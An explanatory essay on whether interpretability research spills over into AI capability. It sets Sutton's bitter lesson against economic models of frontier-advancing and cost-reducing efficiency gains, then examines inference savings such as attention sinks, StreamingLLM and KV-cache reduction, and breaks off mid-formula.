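# Capability spillover from interpretability: raising peak AI capability versus making existing capability cheaper

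## Interpretability, the worry about capability spillover, and the bitter lesson reply

Interpretability is research that explains what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a computer has tuned on examples. Anyone who has the parameters can inspect them all and record every intermediate value the network computes, but none of these numbers is labeled, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they do. Capability spillover is the use of their findings to make AI systems more capable or cheaper, whether or not the researchers intended it.

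Safety concerns motivate much of the research in interpretability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the opacity of current models makes it hard to find firm evidence on whether they deceive people or seek power, because nobody can observe a model thinking about doing so. But an engineer with no interest in deception may want the same research, because understanding how a model works also means understanding where it wastes computation and makes errors. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, disagree about how much to worry about this. One common reassurance is based on Richard Sutton's short essay on the history of AI, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

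### Language models, from training to compression

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters start as random values. During training, a computer runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Developers choose the design, the text and the rule for shifting the parameters, but not what the parameters end up encoding, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog's introduction to the subject, describes language models as "grown, not built".

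Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. A developer pays for training up front, but inference costs money every time a person or program uses the model.

Most large language models are transformers, a design that passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that settle how much information to draw from each earlier token. For every token i, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight it gives to an earlier token j is

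w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all tokens m up to and including i. The weights for one token add up to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. A text of n tokens calls for roughly n²/2 of these comparisons, so doubling the length of the text about quadruples this part of the work.

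A transformer generates text one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change. Software therefore keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at each step. The cache saves a lot of computation, but it grows with every token, and with long documents or many simultaneous users it can take up as much memory as the model's parameters.

Engineers have several ways of shrinking a model after training. Quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, so seven billion parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each instead of 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. Pruning removes parameters, heads or whole layers that contribute little to the output. Both usually reduce accuracy by some amount, which depends on whether the engineer has picked parts that the model can do without. Distillation instead trains a model that is cheaper to run on the outputs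 of another, usually stronger, model.

### What interpretability researchers do

Some interpretability researchers start from a component, such as an attention head, and try to work out what it does. They propose a description of its role and test it by altering the head's output and watching how the model's behavior changes. An often-cited result is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a rare surname appears twice in a document, an induction head helps the model complete it correctly the second time. People often call this work mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering.

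Others start from a concept and look for where the network represents it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's activations (the intermediate values mentioned above). For example, a researcher might train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe detects correlations and provides little evidence about causes, so careful studies add an intervention here too.

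The boundary of interpretability research is disputed, and where it is drawn affects how many cases of spillover can be counted. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, draws it widely in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He includes free-form, ad hoc study of how attention behaves, even where the people doing it relied on intuition and trial and error and would not have called it interpretability. A narrow definition, which admits only the reverse engineering of specific components, leaves far fewer findings that could have spilled over.

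### The worry about spillover

The worry rests on the common observation that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. Biology led to better medicine, and many practical machine learning techniques grew out of earlier basic research. A basic finding about neural networks suggests new hypotheses about how to build them, and anyone who reads the finding can test those hypotheses.

Alignment researchers who set out the argument in 2023 also thought that the more useful a finding is for alignment, the more useful it probably is for capability. One of them suggested that alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write a program by hand, in an ordinary programming language and without any automatic tuning, that performs about as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody can do anything close to this, but a person who could would know a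 great deal about what language models use their parameters for, and would be well placed to design a better one. The same researcher thought that current designs had come mostly from poorly informed guesswork, and saw little sign that they were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

If usefulness for safety and usefulness for capability do rise together, the absence of harm so far is only limited reassurance. The same researchers accepted that most advances in AI had come from high-level insight and trial and error, and that detailed study of particular networks had produced very few. They thought interpretability might be inherently poor at generating capability, or might have lagged too far behind the leading models to be useful, in which case its effects on both safety and capability would arrive together once it caught up. They also expected a few publications to account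 for most of the total effect, good or bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

Some were more pessimistic. They argued that many more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, and that capability is the easier problem, so a finding that helps with both will tend to be used for capability first. On this view, it is safer to study something narrow, such as how a model represents values, than to explore how transformers work in general.

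Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. They argued that because so few people work on interpretability, each published result speeds up that field by a large fraction and the rest of AI hardly at all. Secrecy would also deprive a young field of recruits and of the everyday use that improves its software tools. And several interpretability techniques make a model worse at its task but easier to read, so they hold little appeal for a developer in a hurry. A compromise proposal was to decide case by case, and to publish widely any work with little potential to advance capabilities while showing the rest to a few trusted people first.

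This debate was mostly hypothetical until people noticed *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper on H3, a new language model architecture whose designers had drawn on research into induction heads.

### What Sutton wrote

Sutton, a computer scientist best known for work on reinforcement learning, was writing about how to build AI systems, and his essay does not discuss interpretability. He argues that 70 years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. He attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes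 available, and the methods that make the best use of it perform best.

Sutton supports the argument with four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and according to Sutton they took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and the game's special features, but this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale, combined with learning from self-play.

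In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical approach needed much more computation and won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge, even more computation and huge training sets. In computer vision, early systems searched for edges, simple solid shapes or features that researchers had designed by hand. Modern networks have dropped all of this. They keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

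Sutton finds the same pattern in all four. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up computation through search and learning, the only two classes of method that Sutton names as seeming to scale without limit. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in what people have discovered about space, objects or other agents, because the complexity of such things is endless, and to build in only the general methods by which a system can discover them for itself.

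A qualification in the essay limits how far its argument can be extended. Sutton says that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". In practice they do, because time spent on one is taken from the other, and because knowledge-based methods tend to become complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

According to a 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib, improvements in language processing have followed more reliably from scaling than from clever architecture. The essay defines scaling as making models larger and training them on more data with more computation. Its example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which used a generic architecture and a vast amount of text instead of the linguistics-informed rules that earlier systems had depended on.

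### The bitter lesson reply

In a 2023 online exchange about whether *Hungry Hungry Hippos* had shown the spillover worry to be justified, one alignment researcher briefly used Sutton's essay to answer the worry. The researcher agreed that the designers of several new methods had credited earlier interpretability work. But as far as the researcher knew, none of those methods had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or was a real advance, let alone one that had persisted with scaling. The researcher's explanation was that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks runs into the bitter lesson.

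Suppose a team trains two models with the same amount of computation C, identical except that one includes some modification, and call the difference in their performance G(C). The modification has "persisted with scaling" if G(C) remains worth having as C grows to the size of the largest training runs. It has failed to persist if the gap closes, because the larger unmodified model has learned whatever the modification supplied. Most teams have enough computation to make this comparison only for small C.

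The explanation allowed for exceptions, and attention was the obvious one. The researcher added residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), layer normalization (rescaling that keeps a network's internal values in a workable range) and better ways of representing each token's position in a transformer. The researcher did not conclude that everyone should publish everything, because so few modifications last that each new case reveals little about the next, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

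Potts says that interpretability researchers regularly face the same argument, and that it combines two other skeptical positions. One is that analysis is overrated, because AI is a branch of engineering guided by concrete results, and at this early stage trying things out takes less effort than stopping to develop a theory. The other is that interpretability has not led to major innovations, since it seems to have had no prominent part in recent progress in data selection, architecture, fine-tuning or efficient inference. Skeptics then use Sutton's essay to predict that proposals from interpretability will eventually lose, in so far as they are customized, because simple systems that scale always beat customized systems that draw on human knowledge. Potts denies that these proposals have to be customized.

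Written out as premises and a conclusion, the reply runs:

1. To apply an interpretability finding to a model, an engineer has to build some human insight about how models work into its design or its training.
2. Human insight that engineers build in tends to help at first, and then to stop helping, or to get in the way, as the amount of computation grows.
3. Computation does keep growing, and the lasting gains in AI come from general methods that exploit it.
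4. The record agrees with this: no advance that its inventors credited to interpretability has persisted with scaling or contributed to a state-of-the-art model, so far as those who give the reply are aware.
5. Therefore interpretability research adds little to AI capability, and fear of spillover is a weak reason for not publishing it.

Sutton makes the claims about fading insight and growing computation. People who apply his essay to interpretability add the claim that using interpretability amounts to building in human insight, which Potts rejects. The claim about the record could hold without any of the others, since someone might think Sutton's history is badly exaggerated and still be unable to name a counterexample.

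### Two meanings of "more capable"

The conclusion depends on which of two meanings of "capability" is intended. A frontier-advancing result raises the best performance that the best-resourced developer can reach on a fixed budget. For example, a finding might let that developer train, for the same money, a model that can do what no model could do before. A cost-reducing result lowers the cost of reaching or using a level of capability that already exists. For example, a finding might let engineers fit an existing model onto one processor instead of four. The best model in the world would be no better, but many more people could afford to run a good one.

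The claim that interpretability adds little to capability could mean that it doesn't raise peak capability, that it doesn't make existing capability cheaper, or both. Neither Potts's summary nor the 2023 exchange makes clear which is meant. The distinction matters when deciding what to publish, because a finding that did nothing to help the leading developers could still make an existing capability affordable to people who could not afford it before.

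## What an efficiency gain does: cheaper access and higher peak performance

Most efficiency gains in training both raise peak AI capability and make existing capability cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, using a simple model of training costs. The model also helps identify cases where only one of these effects occurs.

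### One shift, two effects

A developer invests i dollars in training a model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, so the compute budget is b = f_h(i). The developer's algorithms determine how well a model trained with b operations performs, so performance is f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable result, such as accuracy on a test. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, the problems a model can solve in practice. Performance rises smoothly with the budget, but a capability such as adding three-digit numbers can appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

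Both functions have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips improve f_h, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Better architectures and training methods improve f_a. In image classification, they halved the operations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. An interpretability finding that helped with training would also improve f_a, since understanding what an attention head does doesn't change the price of chips.

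When f_a improves, the curve of performance against investment shifts to the left, so reaching a given level of performance costs less. This is the access effect. The new curve also lies above the old one, so a given investment yields more performance. This is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues took both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which introduced them to describe systems that learn more from the same data. In that paper's argument, f(d) is the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d, and more data is assumed to always help. A gain in efficiency makes d as useful as some larger amount g(d) used to be, so performance rises from f(d) to f(g(d)). If neither function has jumps, some amount smaller than d must now be enough for the old performance. Under these assumptions, an efficiency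 gain always produces both effects.

### An invented example with three budgets

The numbers in this example are made up. Performance is a score that rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, which Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If m is the gain and i is the investment in dollars, then

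score = 10 × log₁₀(m × i)

A leading AI company has $1 billion to spend on training, a mid-sized firm has $10 million and a university group has $100,000. With no efficiency gain (m = 1), their models score 90, 70 and 50. Capability X requires 93 points, which would cost $2 billion, so nobody has it.

Now suppose someone publishes a method that makes training four times as efficient. That would be a good result by industry standards. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and once in a while tenfold. A fourfold gain adds 6 points to everyone's score and cuts the cost of X to $500 million, which only the leading company can afford. To reach X, the mid-sized firm needs a 200-fold gain and the university group needs 20,000-fold.

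| Gain available to all | Cost of X | Leading company | Mid-sized firm | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 4-fold | $500 million | 96 | 76 | 56 |
| 200-fold | $10 million | 113 | 93 | 73 |
| 20,000-fold | $100,000 | 133 | 113 | 93 |

The gaps are 20 points in every row because m cancels when one score is subtracted from another. X eventually becomes cheap enough for the university group, but the leading company is still as far ahead and has presumably found capabilities that nobody had when X was new. Pilz and colleagues likewise conclude that access to any given capability spreads, while the largest investors still discover each new one first.

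Equal gains in score can differ in value. Tucker and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in user engagement earns more for a company with more users. They add that when a product becomes useful only above some threshold, a gain that lifts only a few developers over it can make the market more concentrated. In the example, the fourfold gain has this effect because it makes the leading company the only supplier of X.

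Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that budgets stay constant, every developer can use every improvement, and nobody has access to a model that someone else trained. The example also relies on the assumptions that the score has no upper limit and that a gain is worth the same at every scale. When these assumptions fail, an efficiency gain can have one effect without the other.

### Performance ceilings

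Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so training them more efficiently has almost no performance effect, but the access effect is as large as ever. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where performance could still rise but nobody would benefit. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognizes a fixed list of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. In either case, smaller developers catch up. If the score in the example could not exceed 100, a 200-fold gain would put the leading company at 100 and the mid-sized firm at 93, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 7.

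Diminishing returns can do the same thing more gradually. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same progress in hardware and algorithms. The comparison uses a published scaling law for language models, in which loss (a measure of error in predicting the next token) depends on effective compute C as follows:

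L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The gap in loss between the two developers widens at first and then closes because both are approaching the floor of 1.7, even though one budget becomes far larger than the other. The calculation applies to models that predict a fixed body of human text, and its authors are unsure whether it carries over to models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves.

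*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) worked out which measures of performance behave like this when one developer's budget grows exponentially faster than another's. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always disappears eventually. If it has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). The score in the invented example grows like log C, which is too fast, so a company that kept outspending its rivals would keep pulling further ahead.

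The same skill can often be measured on a scale with a ceiling or on one without. Suppose a system's success rate on some task rises from 99% to 99.9%. This is a tiny improvement on a scale that stops at 100%, but Tucker and colleagues calculate that the expected number of successes before the first failure rises from 99 to 999. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so chess programs can't improve their win rate against humans, but the best ones may keep getting stronger relative to each other. Whether a capability has a ceiling therefore depends on what someone wants it for. If people only need performance that is good enough, the access effect matters more.

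### Gains that grow or fade with scale

In the example, m was also the same for everyone. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse. They measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain (m in the example), which is the computation the old method needs for a given result divided by the computation the new method needs.

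From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They class both as compute-dependent. Their estimates for the compute-independent innovations are smaller, at about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary position embedding, a way of representing tokens' relative positions.

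Sanderson and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style language models in two sizes. They tested those two innovations and three others: FlashAttention, which organizes the attention computation to suit a processor's memory; multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values; and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some earlier tokens. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

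| Change to the baseline model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results, which Sanderson and colleagues read as support for their distinction, are fairly weak evidence for it. Multi-query and sparse attention, which they class as compute-dependent, did less harm in the larger model, almost none, but still didn't improve it. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would have kept falling.

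The evidence is better for gains that grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the smaller innovations they tested gave the same gain at every scale, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

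The extrapolation is long because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the exact totals are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. But if the general picture is right, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates that, for someone limited to 10¹⁸ operations, progress has been about half as fast as the usual figures imply.

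In the invented example, if a new method makes training four times as efficient for the leading company, twice as efficient for the mid-sized firm and no more efficient for the university group, their scores rise by 6, 3 and 0 points. Each gap widens from 20 points to 23, and nothing the university group could already train gets cheaper. If the pattern is reversed, the leading company's best model is no better than before and X still costs $2 billion, but the university group scores 56, which used to cost $400,000. In the terms of the bitter lesson reply, this second method fails to persist with scaling, but it still cuts the cost of a modest capability by three quarters.

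A small experiment can make a gain that fades with scale look important, or one that grows with scale look useless. Interpretability researchers who test an idea only on small models therefore have little basis for knowing which effect it would have.

### Gains that one developer keeps secret

OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that leading developers have become reluctant to publish them, for commercial reasons and because of possible misuse, so improvements reach others mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. Until a secret gain spreads, it has a performance effect for its owner but no access effect for anyone else. If the leading company in the example kept the fourfold gain to itself, its lead over the mid-sized firm would grow from 20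 points to 26.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much such advantages matter. It uses training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. From these data, it estimates how much of the variation in scores came from computation, from progress shared by the whole field and from differences between developers. The most efficient developer appeared to need about 60 times less computation than a typical small developer to reach the same score. Only part of that difference can come from secret techniques, because it also includes other differences between developers, such as good data or a strong model to learn from. According to the paper, these advantages show up mostly in small, efficient models and contribute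 little to the best ones.

Unlike a trade secret, a published interpretability finding is available to everyone. A university group can use it straight away, but so can the leading company, which can also combine it with its own unpublished methods.

### Savings that come after training

The formula p = f_a(f_h(i)) leaves out the cost of inference, which multi-query attention reduces. In the original 2019 tests, as Sanderson and colleagues report them, training took 13.0 microseconds per token, compared with 13.2 for ordinary attention, but the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The finished model was about as good as before and far cheaper to use. Since all the heads share one set of keys and values, the KV cache shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads, and the processor has much less to fetch from memory for every new token.

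To include savings of this kind, write the total cost of having and using a capability as

total cost = i + N × c

where N is the number of tokens that the model processes and c is the cost of each. A developer pays both parts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only N × c, so halving c halves the whole cost. The developer's best model is no better as a result, unless the developer spends the money saved on more computation.

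In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how far inference savings can take a user with a fixed budget. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and under the usual training recipe, training computation grows with the square of that number. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the user can afford to run a model ten times larger, which took 100 times as much computation to train. On the scale of the invented example, this adds 20 points, while a tenfold gain in training efficiency adds only 10. Once the user can afford to run the best model available, further savings only reduce the cost of running it.

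### Two tests for a finding

Two tests show whether a finding from interpretability is frontier-advancing, cost-reducing or both:

1. Would the best-resourced developer's best model improve on a fixed budget?
2. Would the lowest cost of an existing capability fall, and for whom?

The first test specifies a fixed budget because the best models improve largely through higher spending. Mertens and colleagues compared the top-scoring model of 2023 in their data, Llama 2 70B, with GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model of early 2025. Training compute had grown by a factor of about 5,000, enough to account for the entire improvement. They also compared the first model to score 15% on the same test with the smallest model from a major developer that could do so later. The later model needed one-fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and developers' own methods explained the difference about equally.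 They estimate that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient in both cases, which contributed little to the improvement in the top models but much of the reduction in compute for the small ones. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are outside estimates, but the pattern held when they left those models out.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons for the cost of running models instead of training them. For a fixed level of performance on several benchmarks, the price fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes a fall of roughly 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. At a fixed price, scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose only about half as fast as the overall trend. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and best models rose 3-fold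 to 18-fold a year.

Estimates vary widely on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the AI risk institute MIRI, looks only at models that reached some capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The 60-fold figure in its title depends partly on how heavily its author chose to weight each capability level.

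If enough cheap AI could do the work of better AI, there would be little need for two tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that it can't, at least in AI research. Economists often model research as though many weak researchers were equivalent to one strong one, which would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the scientist who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of tasks, none of which can fully replace another. AI can perform a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. However cheap AI labor becomes, total output can't exceed what the people would produce alone multiplied by

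(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for σ, AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even if it cost nothing to run. Only AI that could do more of the tasks would raise that limit.

The second test includes "for whom" because people get access to a capability in different ways. Some train a model, some download one, and some pay to use one through its developer's online service. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer who offers a service can charge for it and block misuse, but permanently loses that control by releasing the model's parameters. If a downloadable model becomes cheaper to run, everyone who runs it saves money, whereas the owner of a service can keep the saving as profit.

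| Type of result | Best model on a fixed budget | Lowest cost of an existing capability | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gain that holds at large scale | Improves | Falls | Every developer who knows the method |
| Training gain that fades with scale | Unchanged | Falls for modest capabilities only | Developers with small budgets |
| Inference saving that leaves outputs unchanged | Unchanged, unless the developer spends the saving on more computation | Falls | Anyone who pays to run the model |
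| Lossy compression | Unchanged | Falls, if the compressed model is cheaper than others of the same quality | Mainly people with limited hardware |
| Copying by distillation | Usually unchanged | Falls, often steeply | Developers who can obtain a stronger model's outputs |

Lossy compression, which includes most quantization and pruning, needs the condition in the table because the compressed model is slightly worse than the original. Suppose a model scores 90, and compression cuts its running cost to a quarter but lowers its score to 88. The fair comparison is with a smaller model trained to score 88. Under the rule that training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, the smaller model would cost about 79% as much to run as the original. The compressed model is much cheaper to run than that, and compression would keep its advantage until it lowered the score by about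 12 points.

Unlike the other results, copying is worth roughly the same amount of training whatever the developer's budget. Tucker and colleagues consider efficiency gains that multiply what a developer has, so that f(d) becomes f(a × d), and gains that add a fixed amount to it, so that f(d) becomes f(d + c). They suggest the second form for systems that reuse what they learned from other data, and it also suits copying. If a strong model's outputs were worth $10 million of training to anyone who obtained them, the university group in the invented example would gain 20 points, the mid-sized firm 3 and the leading company less than a tenth of a point.

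## Findings that make trained models cheaper to run

In 2023 and 2024, researchers studying the internals of trained transformers found three properties that affect running costs. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Only some heads need access to tokens far back in a text. A handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Engineers have used all three findings to save memory or time at inference. At best, the resulting methods preserve the quality of a model's outputs, so they are cost-reducing by the two tests above. It is harder to say how much of the saving depended on interpretability, because engineers had sometimes already come close to the same method by trial and error.

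### The size of the KV cache

Most of the savings come from shrinking the KV cache. Take a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where a key-value head is one set of keys and values that one or more attention heads use. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. For every token, the cache holds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

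where the first 2 is there because the software stores both a key and a value. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore takes up 16 GiB. A model with these dimensions might have eight billion parameters, which take up about as much memory again. A processor with 80 GB of memory could hold the model and the caches for three such texts. A large cache also slows the model down, because the processor has to read it again for every new token.

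### Attention sinks

The obvious way to keep the cache small is to delete the oldest tokens. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts that Guangxuan Xiao tried this as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, while working on making a language model handle conversations longer than its training texts. It worked until the first tokens left the cache, and then the model produced gibberish. This was puzzling because those tokens were often just a start marker or a word like "the". Xiao then plotted the attention patterns in Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and saw that most layers directed a large share of their attention to the first tokens, which Xiao named attention sinks.

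Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, attribute the large attention weight on the first token to softmax, the exponential formula that sets a head's weights. These weights are never zero and always add up to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. This happens, for example, when a head that finds earlier mentions of a name processes a text without names. During training, models learn to put the surplus weight on tokens that carry little information. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

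Deleting the attention sink removes the largest term from the softmax denominator. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.9 and all the others share the remaining 0.1. Without the first token, the other weights have to add up to one, so each becomes ten times larger. A head that contributed almost nothing now contributes a lot of irrelevant information, and this happens in many heads at once.

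The remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens, along with a sliding window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of in the original text, so position numbers stay within the range used in training. Xiao and colleagues measured the results as perplexity, which is 10 if the model is as uncertain as it would be with ten equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

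The size of the effect depends on the model. This table gives perplexity on a longer sample of books, with the same total cache size in each row:

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2 and MPT collapse without their first tokens, whereas Pythia and Falcon only perform worse. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models need several sinks when their training texts have no consistent first token. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample, and it needed only that one sink.

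StreamingLLM generated tokens up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the whole window for every new token. Recomputing is very slow, but it was the only other tested method that kept the model's quality. StreamingLLM is no faster than a plain sliding window. It suits a chatbot that needs only the recent conversation, but it doesn't give the model a longer memory, so the model can't answer a question about a chapter that has left the cache.

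Within those limits, the method works on larger models. Llama-2-70B answered a continuous stream of school science questions with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when it got each question separately and 0.1% with a plain sliding window. According to MIT Han Lab, Intel added the method to its software in October 2023, Hugging Face in December, and NVIDIA in January 2024. Researchers also used it in December 2023 to run a model on an iPhone with no limit on the length of its output.

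In this case, the engineering problem came first, then the finding, and the method followed almost immediately. Trial and error would probably have led to the same method soon, because the failure happens exactly when the first token leaves the cache, which is a strong hint about what to keep. A separate team published the same combination of first and recent tokens in 2023 under the name LM-Infinite. The explanation was still useful because it suggested that designers could give models a sink on purpose.

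### Sinks by design

Evan Miller, whom Xiao and colleagues cite, had already proposed changing softmax so that a head can abstain. If s_ij stands for the comparison q_i · k_j / √d, the change adds 1 to the sum:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_m exp(s_im))

When every comparison score is strongly negative, all the attention weights are now close to zero. In tests on models with 160 million parameters, this version still relied partly on the first tokens, and the dedicated sink token worked better.

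OpenAI used a more flexible version in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it pay no attention to any token. As a formula,

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b_h) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

where b_h is one number that head h learns in training. Setting b_h to zero gives Miller's version. Suppose a head compares the current token with ten others and every comparison comes out at −3. Ordinary softmax gives each of them a weight of 0.1. With b_h = 2, each gets about 0.006, and the head contributes only about 6% of what it otherwise would.

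The model card describes the bias as similar to Miller's proposal and to attention sinks, and cites both. MIT Han Lab says the card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, which is stronger than the card's wording supports.

It is also unclear how much money the bias saves. Half the attention layers in gpt-oss attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so heads in those layers soon can't use the first token as a sink. The bias gives them another way to attend to nothing. The memory savings come from the short windows. The larger model has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 64, so at 16 bits its cache for 131,072 tokens would take about 4.5 GiB, compared with 9 GiB if every layer attended to the whole text. But according to the card, the alternating windows follow GPT-3, which came out three years before StreamingLLM. The card's account of the architecture doesn't compare models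 with and without the bias.

More recent work has explained how sinks form. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, start from the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore draws on itself alone, while later ones receive an average of several values. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. In a simplified model where every value has length one and has a component α along a shared direction, the expected squared length of a head's output is

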